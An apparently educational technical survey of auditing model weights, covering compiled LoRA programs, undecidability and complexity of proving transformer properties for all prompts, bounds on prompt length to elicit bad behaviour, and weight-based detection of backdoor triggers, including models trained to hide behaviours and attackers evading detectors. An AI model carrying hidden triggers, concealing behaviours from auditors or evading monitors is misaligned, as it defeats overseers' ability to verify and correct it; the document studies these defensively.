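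The program has two parts. One is a cleaned-up description of the task with a few examples, which the interpreter reads before the user's data. The other is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), thin matrices whose products are added to the interpreter's own weight matrices. Each LoRA contains about 38.5 million numbers and compresses to 23 megabytes. On a test set of everyday text tasks, the small interpreter answered 73.8% correctly with compiled programs and 9.8% with ordinary prompts, while a model with 32 billion weights answered 68.7% correctly with ordinary prompts. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote those test tasks. On descriptions submitted by users, the compiled programs and the large model scored about the same, at 50.7% and 51.9%.

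This is much better for an auditor than a patch that changes with every token, because the program file can be saved, versioned and examined before use, and it stays the same from one email to the next. The auditor needs both the LoRA and the text in the file, since the text also steers the interpreter. The audit should also cover the compressed version, because compression changes the weights. In one test, compressing both the LoRA and the interpreter to about four bits per weight lowered accuracy from 65.8% to 64.5%.

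Fixing the program doesn't remove every control input, because the interpreter is still a language model and an email could contain an instruction of its own. The compiler also generates a new program for each wording of the description, so the same task can have many programs. When Zhang and colleagues combined typing errors, bad grammar and other kinds of noise in the descriptions, accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points, so the programs evidently didn't all behave alike.

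In an earlier version of the system, the compiler did not produce a LoRA. It generated keys and values directly and inserted them into the interpreter's attention layers, as if the model had already read 64 extra tokens. With programs of equal size, this version scored 50.4% and the LoRA version scored 56.5%. Both versions serve the same purpose, but the earlier one does not change the weights, and neither do the programs for the Italian group's interpreters.

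Zhang and colleagues list several related systems. Text-to-LoRA generates a LoRA from a description of a task. Doc-to-LoRA, SHINE and Generative Adapter generate one from a document or other context, so that a model can answer questions about it later. All of these systems produce weights that someone can keep, unlike designs that rewrite their weights continuously.

| Design | Generated at run time | What an auditor could save |
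|---|---|---|
| Recurrent hypernetwork | Row multipliers, at every step | A log of the multipliers for one input |
| Linear attention or delta rule | A matrix in each layer, updated at every token | The matrices after a given context |
| Test-time-training layer | Fast weights, updated by gradient steps | A snapshot, with the update rule |
| Ordinary prompted transformer | Keys and values for every token | The prompt, or its keys and values |
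| Text-to-LoRA system | One LoRA per description or document | The complete LoRA, for repeated use |

### Which weights to audit

"Weight audit" could now refer to any of three different audits, covering the slow weights, the weights generated for one context, or the set of all weights the system could generate.

The slow weights are the easiest to obtain, and they stay the same, so a conclusion drawn from them remains valid until someone retrains the system. In the fast-weight example, they determine the ratio between the two outputs but not the sign.

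Once the weights for one context exist, the auditor can use any method that works on an ordinary network with known weights, but the conclusion covers only that context. This is still worthwhile for a LoRA that will process a million emails, which is why some designs check generated weights before using them. In an ordinary transformer, however, the patch lasts for only one token, so the auditor might as well save the prompt and rerun the model.

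The auditor also has to establish that the weights in use are the ones that passed inspection. Matching files confirm this. If the files differ, the behaviour may or may not have changed, because many different settings of the weights compute the same function (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*). For example, swapping two units in a layer along with all their connections changes the file but not the network's outputs.

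A certificate that holds for every control input must cover all the weights that g(z) can produce as z ranges over the control set. It is often easier to check a larger set that contains all these weights and is simpler to describe. A certificate for the larger set is still sound, but a failure found there may involve weights that no control input produces.

How useful this is depends on the generator. In the one-weight example, the larger set is the interval from −1 to 1. In Program-as-Weights, every LoRA is a mixture of shared matrices that are fixed after training. There are seven kinds of LoRA, each with two halves, and each half mixes 64 matrices, so 7 × 2 × 64 = 896 mixing numbers determine all the LoRA weights in a layer. An auditor could in principle work out the range of those numbers and reason about every mixture at once, but a verifier would then have to bound products of uncertain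 weights.

Another approach relies on smoothness. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues note that a hypernetwork with a bounded Lipschitz constant cannot generate very different networks from nearby control inputs. The constant is the largest possible ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. They raise this as a possible obstacle to accuracy, but it could help an auditor. If the constant is 10, any control input within 0.01 of one already checked gives weights within 0.1 of the checked weights. The auditor would still have to show that all weights within that distance meet the specification, and the number of checks grows rapidly with the size of the control input. Covering a control input of four numbers between 0 and 1 at that spacing takes 100 million points, and most control inputs have many more than four numbers.

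With fast weights, the set of matrices a layer might hold can include every matrix of the layer's size. For example, if the slow weights can produce any key and any value, two inputs are enough to write any two-by-two matrix. The first input stores the left column under the key (1, 0), and the second stores the right column under the key (0, 1). An auditor can therefore certify properties of the generated weights only to the extent that the slow weights or the permitted inputs restrict what can be written.

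In an ordinary transformer, the corresponding set contains the weight changes for every token in every possible context. Nobody has a short description of that set, and computing any one of the changes requires running the model on the prompt that causes it. Proving something about all of them is therefore as hard as proving it about all prompts.

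## What theory says about proving a property for every prompt

Computer scientists have proved that establishing a property of a network for all its inputs ranges from impossible in general to possible but slow, depending on the assumptions. Their theorems concern idealised networks, so how far they apply to a real language model also depends on those assumptions.

### One transformer that can run any program

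The Italian group's interpreters could imitate only networks up to a fixed size. In *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer has no such limit if its output can be as long as necessary. They constructed a single finite transformer and showed that, for every computable function, some finite prompt makes it compute that function on every input. A function is computable if it can be computed by a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a fixed list of rules and an unlimited tape for reading and writing symbols. A Turing machine can compute anything that an ordinary program can.

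The prompt contains a program. Qiu and colleagues designed a small programming language for a machine with two tapes, A and B, whose cells each hold a 0 or a 1. An instruction can move one cell left or right, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another line if the current cell holds a particular value, or halt. For example, this program replaces the bit in the current cell of tape A with its opposite:

| Line | Instruction |
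|---|---|
| 0 | If the cell holds 1, jump to line 3 |
| 1 | Write 1 |
| 2 | Halt |
| 3 | Write 0 |
| 4 | Halt |

The prompt lists the instructions in order, most of them as a single token. A program can have any number of lines but the transformer's vocabulary is finite, so Qiu and colleagues encode a jump by its distance. For example, "jump three lines ahead" becomes a jump token, three plus signs and an end mark. The vocabulary has 23 tokens in total.

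The transformer executes the program by writing out its steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each step records an instruction or the outcome of a jump. The transformer has no tape, but it can work out what the tape would contain from this record, for instance by counting moves left and right. When the program halts, the transformer writes the answer. Without the written steps, a transformer of this kind can't even determine whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even.

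The proof assumes exact arithmetic, though Qiu and colleagues show that the number of bits required grows only with the logarithm of the sum of the input length and the running time. It replaces the softmax in each attention layer with a "hardmax", which gives all the attention to the highest-scoring token, or splits it equally among tied tokens. The transformer always picks the highest-scoring next token, and nothing limits the length of its output. Qiu and colleagues chose the weights by hand, so the theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training produces them.

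### Three questions that people merge

Some writers draw sweeping conclusions from the theory of computation. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) argues from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop, that computers and artificial agents cannot predict the outcome of their algorithms before running them. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* combines the halting problem with Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable. When people apply such arguments to the safety of a network, they tend to merge three questions:

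- Is a universal network, one that can run any program, safe under every prompt?
- Is a network safe under one particular prompt, however long its output?
- Does any input make a given network violate its specification?

For the transformer that Qiu and colleagues built, "safe under every prompt" is usually false. If the specification forbids a certain answer, someone can easily write a prompt containing a program that writes that answer and halts, so no auditor can certify that the network meets the specification. The network meets a specification under every prompt only if every program satisfies it. One example is "every output token is one of the 23", which is the same kind of property as the robot's top speed.

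The question about one prompt and unlimited output is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer every instance correctly. Suppose a method could always determine whether this transformer would ever give the forbidden answer after a given prompt. For any program, we could write a prompt that makes the transformer run the program, discard its result and then give the forbidden answer. The transformer would give that answer only if the program halts, so the method would solve the halting problem.

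Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. If such an algorithm existed, we could write a program that runs it on the program's own code, then loops forever if the algorithm predicts halting and halts otherwise, so the prediction would be wrong.

The halting problem rules out a single method that works for every program, but we can still predict what many programs will do. For example, we can tell without running it that a two-line program will run forever if it writes 0 and then jumps back to the start whenever the cell holds 0. The claim in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* is therefore too strong. An auditor can catch any violation that occurs by running the transformer for long enough. Proving that a violation will never occur is harder, because one could still follow a clean run of any length.

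The question about any input to a given network is the closest of the three to an ordinary verification problem. It doesn't assume that the network is universal or runs forever, and its difficulty depends heavily on the network.

### Why ReLU networks are already hard

Bollig's proof that verification is decidable for ReLU networks does not establish how much computation it takes. Complexity theorists treat a method as fast if its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. The problem of whether any input violates a linear specification is in NP for ReLU networks, because the evidence can be a list of which units are on and off. Once that list is fixed, the network is linear, and standard methods can find a violating input that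 fits the list, if there is one, in polynomial time.

The question is also NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers believe that none exists. We can prove that the question is NP-complete by turning a logic puzzle, the satisfiability problem, which is itself NP-complete, into a network. The puzzle is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "p or q or not r".

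Give the network an input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 standing for true. For the condition above, add the term

ReLU(r − p − q)

which equals 1 if p and q are false and r is true, and 0 for every other combination of true and false. Then, for each variable, add a term such as

p − ReLU(2p − 1)

which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network outputs the sum of all these terms, so it outputs zero exactly when its inputs solve the puzzle. The specification "the output is always above zero" therefore holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and a fast verifier would solve every puzzle of this kind.

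Someone who finds a violation can prove it briefly, but a proof that no violation exists may have to be very long. Most complexity theorists believe that, in any fixed proof system, some unsolvable puzzles have no short proof that they are unsolvable. If they are right, some networks meet their specifications but have no certificate short enough to be practical.

### Transformers and the tiling problem

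*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether an algorithm can determine, for any transformer encoder, whether there is an input it accepts. These encoders read a whole input and return a single number, and they accept the input if that number is 1. Many verification problems contain this question, for example whether a message filter ever accepts a message with certain forbidden symbols.

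They proved that the question is undecidable by building encoders that check tilings. A tiling puzzle has a finite set of tile types, rules about which types may be neighbours, and a required first and last tile. The rows contain one tile, two tiles, three tiles and so on, and the puzzle is to decide whether some number of rows can be filled within the rules. No algorithm can do this for every set of rules, because tilings can simulate computers. Each row can represent a computer's memory at one moment, and the rules can force each row to follow correctly from the previous one. A valid tiling then exists only if the program halts.

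The encoder reads the tiles row by row as one sequence. Its first two layers calculate each tile's row and column from its position. For each tile, the third layer's three attention heads find the previous tile, the next tile and the tile in the same column of the next row. For example, counting rows, columns and positions from 0, the tile in row 2, column 1 is at position 4, and the tile in the same column of row 3 is at position 7. Small ReLU networks then check the neighbour rules, and the fourth layer collects the results. The encoder accepts a sequence only if every check succeeds, so it accepts some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

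This construction doesn't need chain of thought, but it requires inputs of unlimited length, numbers that can represent every position exactly, and hardmax attention. Sälzer and colleagues show that the question is undecidable even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input length. They don't know whether the same holds for softmax attention. They also point out that their theorem rules out only automatic methods that are both sound and complete, where a complete method confirms every true property, so a sound verifier that sometimes returns "unknown" is still possible.

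### Limits on length and precision

The question becomes decidable if we limit the input to n tokens, because an algorithm can then try every input. Sälzer and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete if we write n as n tally marks, and NEXPTIME-complete if we write n in binary. NEXPTIME resembles NP, except that the evidence can be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check. The two results describe the same task but measure its size differently. The number 1,000 takes ten binary digits to write, but reading an input of 1,000 tokens takes at least 1,000 steps. Tally marks are the more natural measure for an auditor whose model has 1,000 positions.

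Fixing the number of bits per number also makes the question decidable, even for inputs of unlimited length. An encoder with fixed precision can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so a very long input contains stretches that could be removed without changing the output. If the encoder's position signals repeat at regular intervals, the shortest accepted input is at most exponentially long in the encoder's size, which puts the question in NEXPTIME. With arbitrary position signals, the question is NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in that class. NEXPTIME-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas NP-complete problems are only widely believed to have none.

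*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves an even harder case. It analyses fixed-precision transformers in which each attention head picks a single token, taking the leftmost or rightmost if several tie. Determining whether such a transformer accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that can be solved with exponential memory. Under standard assumptions, every algorithm for it needs at least doubly exponential time in the worst case. This is consistent with the NEXPTIME bound, which applies to a model that handles attention differently.

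The difficulty comes from how much a small transformer can express. In one example, a program in a language equivalent to these transformers accepts only sequences of numbered entries that count from 0000 to 1111. Each entry has four binary digits, a letter and a separator, so the shortest accepted input has 16 × 6 = 96 symbols. With 20 digits, it would have about 23 million symbols, though the program that checks the count need not be much larger. Bergsträßer and colleagues extend this idea to obtain transformers whose shortest accepted input has a length doubly exponential in the transformer's size. They also prove that determining whether two transformers accept the same inputs is EXPSPACE-complete. An auditor would face this question when checking that an update left behaviour unchanged.

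Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, obtained related results for state space models, the family that includes Mamba. These models read one token at a time and update a list of numbers called the state:

hₜ = gate(xₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + inc(xₜ)

The gate determines how much of the old state remains, and inc(xₜ) is what the new token adds. In the undecidability proof, the input lists the supposed steps of a simple machine with two counters. The state tracks the counters, and the rest of the model checks that every step is legal and that the machine halts.

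When the gate depends on the token and the precision is constant, the question is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly in exponential time. For models with a constant gate at fixed precision, Alsmann and Lange prove a weaker lower bound of NP-hardness. Gating that depends on the input may therefore make verification harder, but nobody has proved that it does, and a better proof could show that the two cases are equally hard.

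| Network | Limits | Does any input produce the given output? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Inputs in a stated range | NP-complete |
| Encoder (Sälzer and colleagues) | None | Undecidable |
| Encoder (Sälzer and colleagues) | Maximum length, in tally marks | NP-complete |
| Encoder (Sälzer and colleagues) | Fixed precision, arbitrary position signals | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Transformer with single-token attention (Bergsträßer and colleagues) | Fixed precision | EXPSPACE-complete |
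| State space model with input-dependent gates (Alsmann and Lange) | None | Undecidable |
| State space model with input-dependent gates (Alsmann and Lange) | Maximum length, in tally marks | NP-complete |
| State space model with input-dependent gates (Alsmann and Lange) | Constant precision | PSPACE-complete |

### What changes for a real context window

Real language models have a limited context, so undecidability isn't the practical obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 1,000 positions, the number of full-length prompts is

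50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4699.

Whether a property holds for every prompt is decidable, because an algorithm could try them all. But a computer that had tested a billion billion prompts per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36. Any feasible proof has to cover huge numbers of prompts at once.

Finite limits affect the three questions differently. The question about one particular prompt becomes easy. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token and stops after 1,000 tokens, the auditor can run it once and read the result. A universal network is no longer fully universal, because its context fits only short programs and short runs. But a program that prints a short forbidden answer is also short, so "safe under every prompt" may well remain false. The question about any input remains hard, because it is NP-complete even with a limit on length.

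An NP-complete problem may still be tractable in a particular case. These theorems describe how the worst-case difficulty of verification grows with network size, but they don't determine how long it takes to verify any particular network. For a single model with a finite context, the property either holds or doesn't, and a clever argument might establish which quickly.

### Short prompts for unlikely behaviour

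The worst-case theorems don't tell us whether a well-behaved language model has a prompt that makes it misbehave, or how long such a prompt would be. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, derived a length at which one must exist, under certain assumptions. They treat the model as a probability distribution P over texts and write it as a mixture:

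P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component with initial weight α, and P₊ is a well-behaved one. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good.

A prompt changes the weights of the components through Bayes' rule. If P₋ would produce the prompt a hundred times as often as P₊, reading it multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by a hundred. Wolf and colleagues assume that sentences drawn from P₋ favour it by a factor of at least e^β each, on average in logarithmic terms. They also assume that P₋ has an average score of at most some negative number γ after every prompt. Then, for any small ε, some prompt lowers the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

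(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

Their experiments with Llama models suggest values of 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. With ε = 0.1, those ranges give prompt lengths of two to seven sentences, rounded up. Making the ill-behaved component much rarer adds little protection because the length depends on the logarithm of 1/α. If β is 5, making α a thousand times smaller adds only about 1.4 sentences. Choosing the best of n responses adds (log n)/β sentences.

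Nobody can extract the true P₋ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a stand-in. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to show the negative side of agreeableness, then prompted the original with text from this copy. Using the formula, they estimated that about three sentences would change the original's behaviour, which was close to the number needed in practice. Adding an instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

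The theorem assumes that the model contains a component that behaves badly after every prompt and remains distinguishable from the rest. This is a stronger condition than non-zero probability, although the theorem is sometimes summarised as "any behaviour with non-zero probability can be elicited". A tiny probability for one bad sentence doesn't imply that such a component exists. A language model that samples tokens from its full softmax output gives every text some non-zero probability, at least in exact arithmetic, so it can't meet a specification that forbids a text outright. A useful specification has to cap the text's probability instead. Wolf and colleagues support the theorem's assumptions with proxies for a few traits, and their guarantee covers only the next sentence the model writes.

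Where the assumptions hold, a low rate of bad behaviour on ordinary prompts cannot certify behaviour on all prompts. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length might in theory provide some protection, but an auditor can't use their formula to certify a length limit. The formula gives a length at which a harmful prompt must exist, and shorter harmful prompts may exist too.

### Networks built so that a proof exists

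The best reply to the undecidability results is that we don't have to verify arbitrary networks. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can determine, for every possible AI system, whether it satisfies a given specification. They derive this from Rice's theorem, under which a property of what programs compute is undecidable if some programs have it and others don't. But they argue that engineers can start with components proven to have a property, combine them only in ways that preserve it, and obtain infinitely many systems with the same guarantee.

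Bollig's lecture notes describe a two-layer transformer encoder that outputs zero exactly when a string of brackets is well formed. A string is well formed if no closing bracket comes too early and the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. One part of the computation checks the first condition and another checks the second, so the design provides a proof for strings of every length, even though the general question about encoders is undecidable.

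Melo and colleagues particularly emphasise halting. An ordinary network performs a fixed number of operations and then stops, and so does a chain of such networks. If the input has L bits, an auditor can in principle check all 2^L inputs. They explain in an earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), that placing a language model in an agent's loop can remove the guarantee that the system stops, and that a counter that ends the loop after a set number of steps restores it. They acknowledge that halting makes a system's safety decidable but doesn't ensure it.

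For a language model with a limit on its output, that helps little, since the model already stops. In the same version, Melo and colleagues give 2^80 as an example of a tractable amount of computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is enough to check every prompt of five tokens, but not every prompt of six.

They also answer the objection that real computers are finite by claiming that verifying one computer requires a much larger one. This is true of exhaustive checking, but a proof can be far smaller than the set of cases it covers. For example, a single proof about the two-unit network covers infinitely many control inputs between 0 and 1.

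Building from proven parts is harder with trained models. Halting carries over when we connect two networks, but many other properties don't. For example, two components that each at most double their input can together quadruple it. Training also adjusts all the weights to reduce an average error, and an ordinary training step can invalidate a proof about the network's behaviour under every prompt. Starting with safe components therefore isn't enough unless the architecture guarantees the property for any weights.

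Melo and colleagues give a simple example of a guarantee that holds for any weights. If a network is supposed to output a probability, a final function can force every output into the range from 0 to 1. They extend this to a filter that runs a "judge" program on each output and substitutes an approved response if the judge rejects it. The judge accepts every output of the combined system, provided that the network and the judge both halt. They acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is writing the judge.

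The theorems don't show that trained models are as hard to verify as the networks in the proofs, whose designers chose the weights to execute programs or check tilings. A trained model might have regularities that make some useful properties provable. But an assistant that follows a wide range of instructions resembles a universal network in that a prompt can often describe the forbidden behaviour directly. Theory doesn't settle which specifications such a model meets, and Bollig knows of only a few works on verifying transformers.

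## Detecting hidden triggers from statistics of the weights

A trigger is a rare input pattern that switches a network to hidden behaviour. Researchers call the trigger and the behaviour together a backdoor, or a Trojan. Triggers are the hardest control inputs for an auditor, because only the person who planted one knows what it is. Suppose someone fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on a small extra dataset) to answer questions correctly unless the prompt starts with a certain two-word phrase, in which case it agrees with any wrong answer the user suggests. Ordinary tests will almost certainly miss this, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion such phrases even if each word is a single token, and the auditor doesn't know that the trigger has two words.

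Detectors try to avoid searching for the trigger by checking whether a network's weights resemble those of networks with triggers or differ from those of clean networks. How well this works depends on whether the auditor has only the weights, also has a clean earlier version of the model, or can also run the model.

### Classifiers that use only the weights

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the size of a network's weights reveals a hidden trigger. It might, because a small pattern has to cause a strong reaction, which could require unusually large weights. The test used image classifiers from TrojAI, a US government research programme that published sets of clean and tampered networks as detection challenges. Average weight size identified tampered networks no better than chance, but a classifier given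 the size of each weight matrix separately was right 64% of the time.

Their own detector treats the weights as one long list w₁, …, wₙ and computes

p = σ(a₁w₁ + … + aₙwₙ + b)

where σ is the logistic function and p is the estimated probability of a trigger. They fit the coefficients to networks labelled clean or tampered, after keeping only the 1,000 weights that best separated the two groups individually. If all the networks started from a common original, they first subtracted its weights. For networks trained from scratch, they sorted the weights in each matrix by value, because the order of a network's units is arbitrary.

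Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen network with a trigger gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. For example, if three clean networks score 1, 2 and 5 and two networks with triggers score 3 and 6, the network with a trigger scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

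On five of six TrojAI rounds, Huster and colleagues' main detector had an AUROC between 0.89 and 1.00. On the remaining round, where the test networks had different triggers from the training networks and came from a different distribution, it had 0.52. The detector doesn't always fail on new triggers. In a smaller experiment, a version trained on one trigger pattern scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on another. But an auditor can't know in advance whether it will fail. For a difficult object-detection round from February 2023, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives an AUROC of 0.76 for a more elaborate gradient-based method and describes this as a significant improvement.

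The method also needs about 50 labelled networks of the same architecture to work well. That is feasible for small image classifiers, but nobody has 50 labelled versions of a frontier language model, half of them with known backdoors. Huster and colleagues suspect that a trigger is harder to detect in a large network with spare capacity than in a small one that needs all its weights for its main task.

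### Weight Oracles

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tried to avoid using tampered examples. They used a 3-billion-weight version of the language model Qwen 2.5 to read one-block transformers with about 2,000 weights, which sort four-token sequences into ten classes. They split each weight matrix into rows and converted each row into a form that the language model can process like a token, with a label for the matrix it came from.

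The researchers first tested whether a language model can learn to calculate with weights. When it multiplied a matrix by a vector, its accuracy stayed at chance for about 2,000 training steps, then jumped to about 92%. But it couldn't learn to compute a full ReLU-like layer in a single step. Its accuracy stayed at 45%, which a classifier can reach by ignoring the layer's weights and using only the numbers that skip past the layer. The researchers then split the computation into five multiplications and used ordinary code for the remaining steps. This system predicted the outputs of unseen networks with 99% accuracy.

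For trigger detection, the reader was trained on about 4,400 small networks to answer 17 fixed questions, such as whether a network has dead neurons or a dominant pathway through its attention layer. Some of the networks were normal and others had harmless anomalies, including enlarged weights, units set to zero, added noise and no training. None had a backdoor, though some came fairly close to having one, because one token pushed the answer towards a particular class wherever it appeared.

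At test time the reader answers 13 of the questions, and the researchers combine its answers into one suspicion score. For a plain trigger that always appears in the first position, the AUROC was 0.93. At the threshold that caught 94% of the tampered networks, the reader also flagged 20% of the clean ones. Across a mixture of four trigger types, the AUROC fell to 0.81. Kabra and colleagues compared the reader on each type with a statistic they had designed by hand:

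| Type of trigger | Hand-designed statistic | Weight Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Trained to look normal to hand-designed detectors | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Made deliberately faint | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Works through a different part of the network | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The hand-designed statistic did slightly better than the reader on the plain triggers but no better than guessing on the last two types. The reader did reasonably well on all four. The test set had only 50 tampered networks, about a dozen of each type, so small differences in the table mean little.

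It's unclear how much the language model contributes. A simple classifier attached to its early layers reached 0.88, and Kabra and colleagues didn't compare the language model with a smaller detector trained on the same anomalies. Starting from the version that had learned to simulate networks lowered the AUROC on the mixture from 0.81 to 0.73, which suggests that the language model mostly detects unusual statistics and doesn't follow the computation. It also can't identify the trigger, because it never receives the table that converts tokens into numbers.

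The biggest limitation is network size. A language model with 2 billion weights is a million times larger than these networks, and Kabra and colleagues expect their method of feeding in weights to become impractical for networks with more than a few million weights.

### Most flagged networks would be clean

A 94% detection rate sounds good, but its practical value depends on how common triggers are. Suppose a repository contains 10,000 small networks and 1 in 100 has a plain trigger. With the Weight Oracle's rates we would expect:

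| | Has a trigger | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 94 | 1,980 | 2,074 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 7,920 | 7,926 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

If 1 in 100 networks had a trigger, about 95% of the flagged networks would be clean, or roughly 21 for every one with a trigger. For half of the flagged networks to have a trigger, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to just under 1%, with no drop in the detection rate. If 1 in 10 networks had a trigger, 66% of the flagged ones would still be clean.

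The detector could still be useful for screening, since it narrows closer examination to about a fifth of the repository. But its detection and false-alarm rates are uncertain because they come from tests on 50 networks of each kind, in which it caught 47 tampered networks and wrongly flagged 10 clean ones. The 95% confidence intervals are about 83% to 99% for detection and 10% to 34% for false alarms.

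### Comparing a model with its clean base

Many suspect models are fine-tuned versions of a public model, which researchers call the base. If the auditor trusts the base, subtracting its weights leaves only what fine-tuning changed:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_base

Several methods then apply singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces. Each piece takes one input direction, stretches it by a factor called a singular value, and turns it into one output direction. The input directions are all perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 5) and (1, 0) splits into a piece that sends (0, 1) to (5, 0), with singular value 5, and a piece that sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), with singular value 1.

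If ΔW were this matrix, fine-tuning would have changed the layer's response to the second input direction most. A LoRA adapter is already a weight difference, so the auditor doesn't need to subtract anything. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports a detector based on such patterns that perfectly separated clean from poisoned adapters in held-out tests on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The paper leaves the case of attackers who know about the detector to future work.

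Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, notes that this detector needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. Khilar also cites a similar detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

Khilar's own method needs no poisoned examples and identifies a candidate trigger. It measures how strongly ΔW acts on each token's vector, since training a model to detect a token should change how the model responds to it. Suppose ΔW is the matrix above, and tokens A and B have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). ΔW turns these into vectors of length 1 and 5, so B looks more suspicious.

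But fine-tuning the same base model tends to amplify the same directions, whatever the training data. In Khilar's tests, the token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tuned models. If B averages 4.8 in those models with a standard deviation of 0.2, its score of 5 is only one standard deviation above average. If A averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its score of 1 is six standard deviations above average, so A becomes the leading candidate.

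For a model whose trigger was "Quartz ledger:", this method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It ranked a piece of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, across two kinds of small language model. The method runs the trusted base model once and never runs the suspect model.

Khilar also reports limitations. The models had well under a billion weights, and their task was artificial. When Khilar restored every weight that the method examines to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so those weights reflected a side effect of the trigger rather than its mechanism. Attackers who designed their training around the method reduced its success to zero, in one case without weakening the backdoor or the model's ordinary performance.

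Weight differences can also reveal a new general trait. An auditor can fine-tune one copy of a model towards malice and another towards its opposite, then subtract the second set of weights from the first. The auditor then measures the cosine similarity between the resulting direction and a suspect model's ΔW, which is 1 if the two directions match and 0 if they are perpendicular. Models that had become broadly malicious after training on a narrow dataset usually scored higher than controls, and the comparison didn't require a prompt that brought out the malice. However, the auditor must choose the trait in advance, and a high score doesn't show which prompts bring it out.

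### Methods that also run the model

Some methods described as weight analysis use the weights only to choose what to monitor while the model runs. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) computes ΔW for two matrices in every layer and keeps the output directions with the largest singular values, 20 from each matrix by default. Its monitor measures the cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction as the model processes a prompt. It raises an alarm if any similarity falls outside the range seen on earlier prompts.

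Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on 13 models with backdoors. It flagged between 44% and 100% of responses to prompts containing the trigger, and at most 1.2% of normal traffic. In nine of the models, it flagged every response to a prompt containing the trigger. The monitor still needs the clean base model, because using the suspect model's weights directly gave perfect results on some models and nearly random ones on others. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method can evade it.

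They prove a limit on the false alarm rate. Suppose the monitor has already seen n − 1 normal prompts and the next one comes from the same source. Each of the n prompts is equally likely to have the highest similarity along a given direction, so the newest has the highest with probability 1/n, and the lowest with the same probability. With t directions, the probability of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has t = 2 × 20 × 32 = 1,280 directions, so after a million prompts the limit is about 0.26%. They prove no such limit for missed triggers, and the monitor missed more than half of the triggers in the hardest model.

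Singular value decomposition can also help an auditor find behaviour that a model has been trained to hide. The auditor reduces each weight difference to its largest rank-one component, adds these components back to the base model and asks the resulting model about its unusual behaviours. This method was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and have been trained not to admit to it. Another language model was allowed ten guesses per model based on the answers. Its guesses included the hidden behaviour 85% to 98% of the time if the model had learned it from documents describing it, but only 18% to 38% of the time if the model had learned it from example conversations.

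A possible explanation is that the largest piece holds the behaviour and the smaller ones hold the training to conceal it, but nobody has confirmed this. The method also benefits from the model having only one secret. On another model, which had 52 hidden biases, the rank-one version revealed none of them.

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what its fine-tuning changed. Each test model referred to a secret topic only when the prompt began with a particular code. On a five-point scale for how closely the answer matched the topic, one Qwen model scored 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 when asked without it. But adapters trained to report the code itself got 0 of 100 right on each of five models. An adapter trained on secret topics was also nearly useless for describing models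 trained on news stories.

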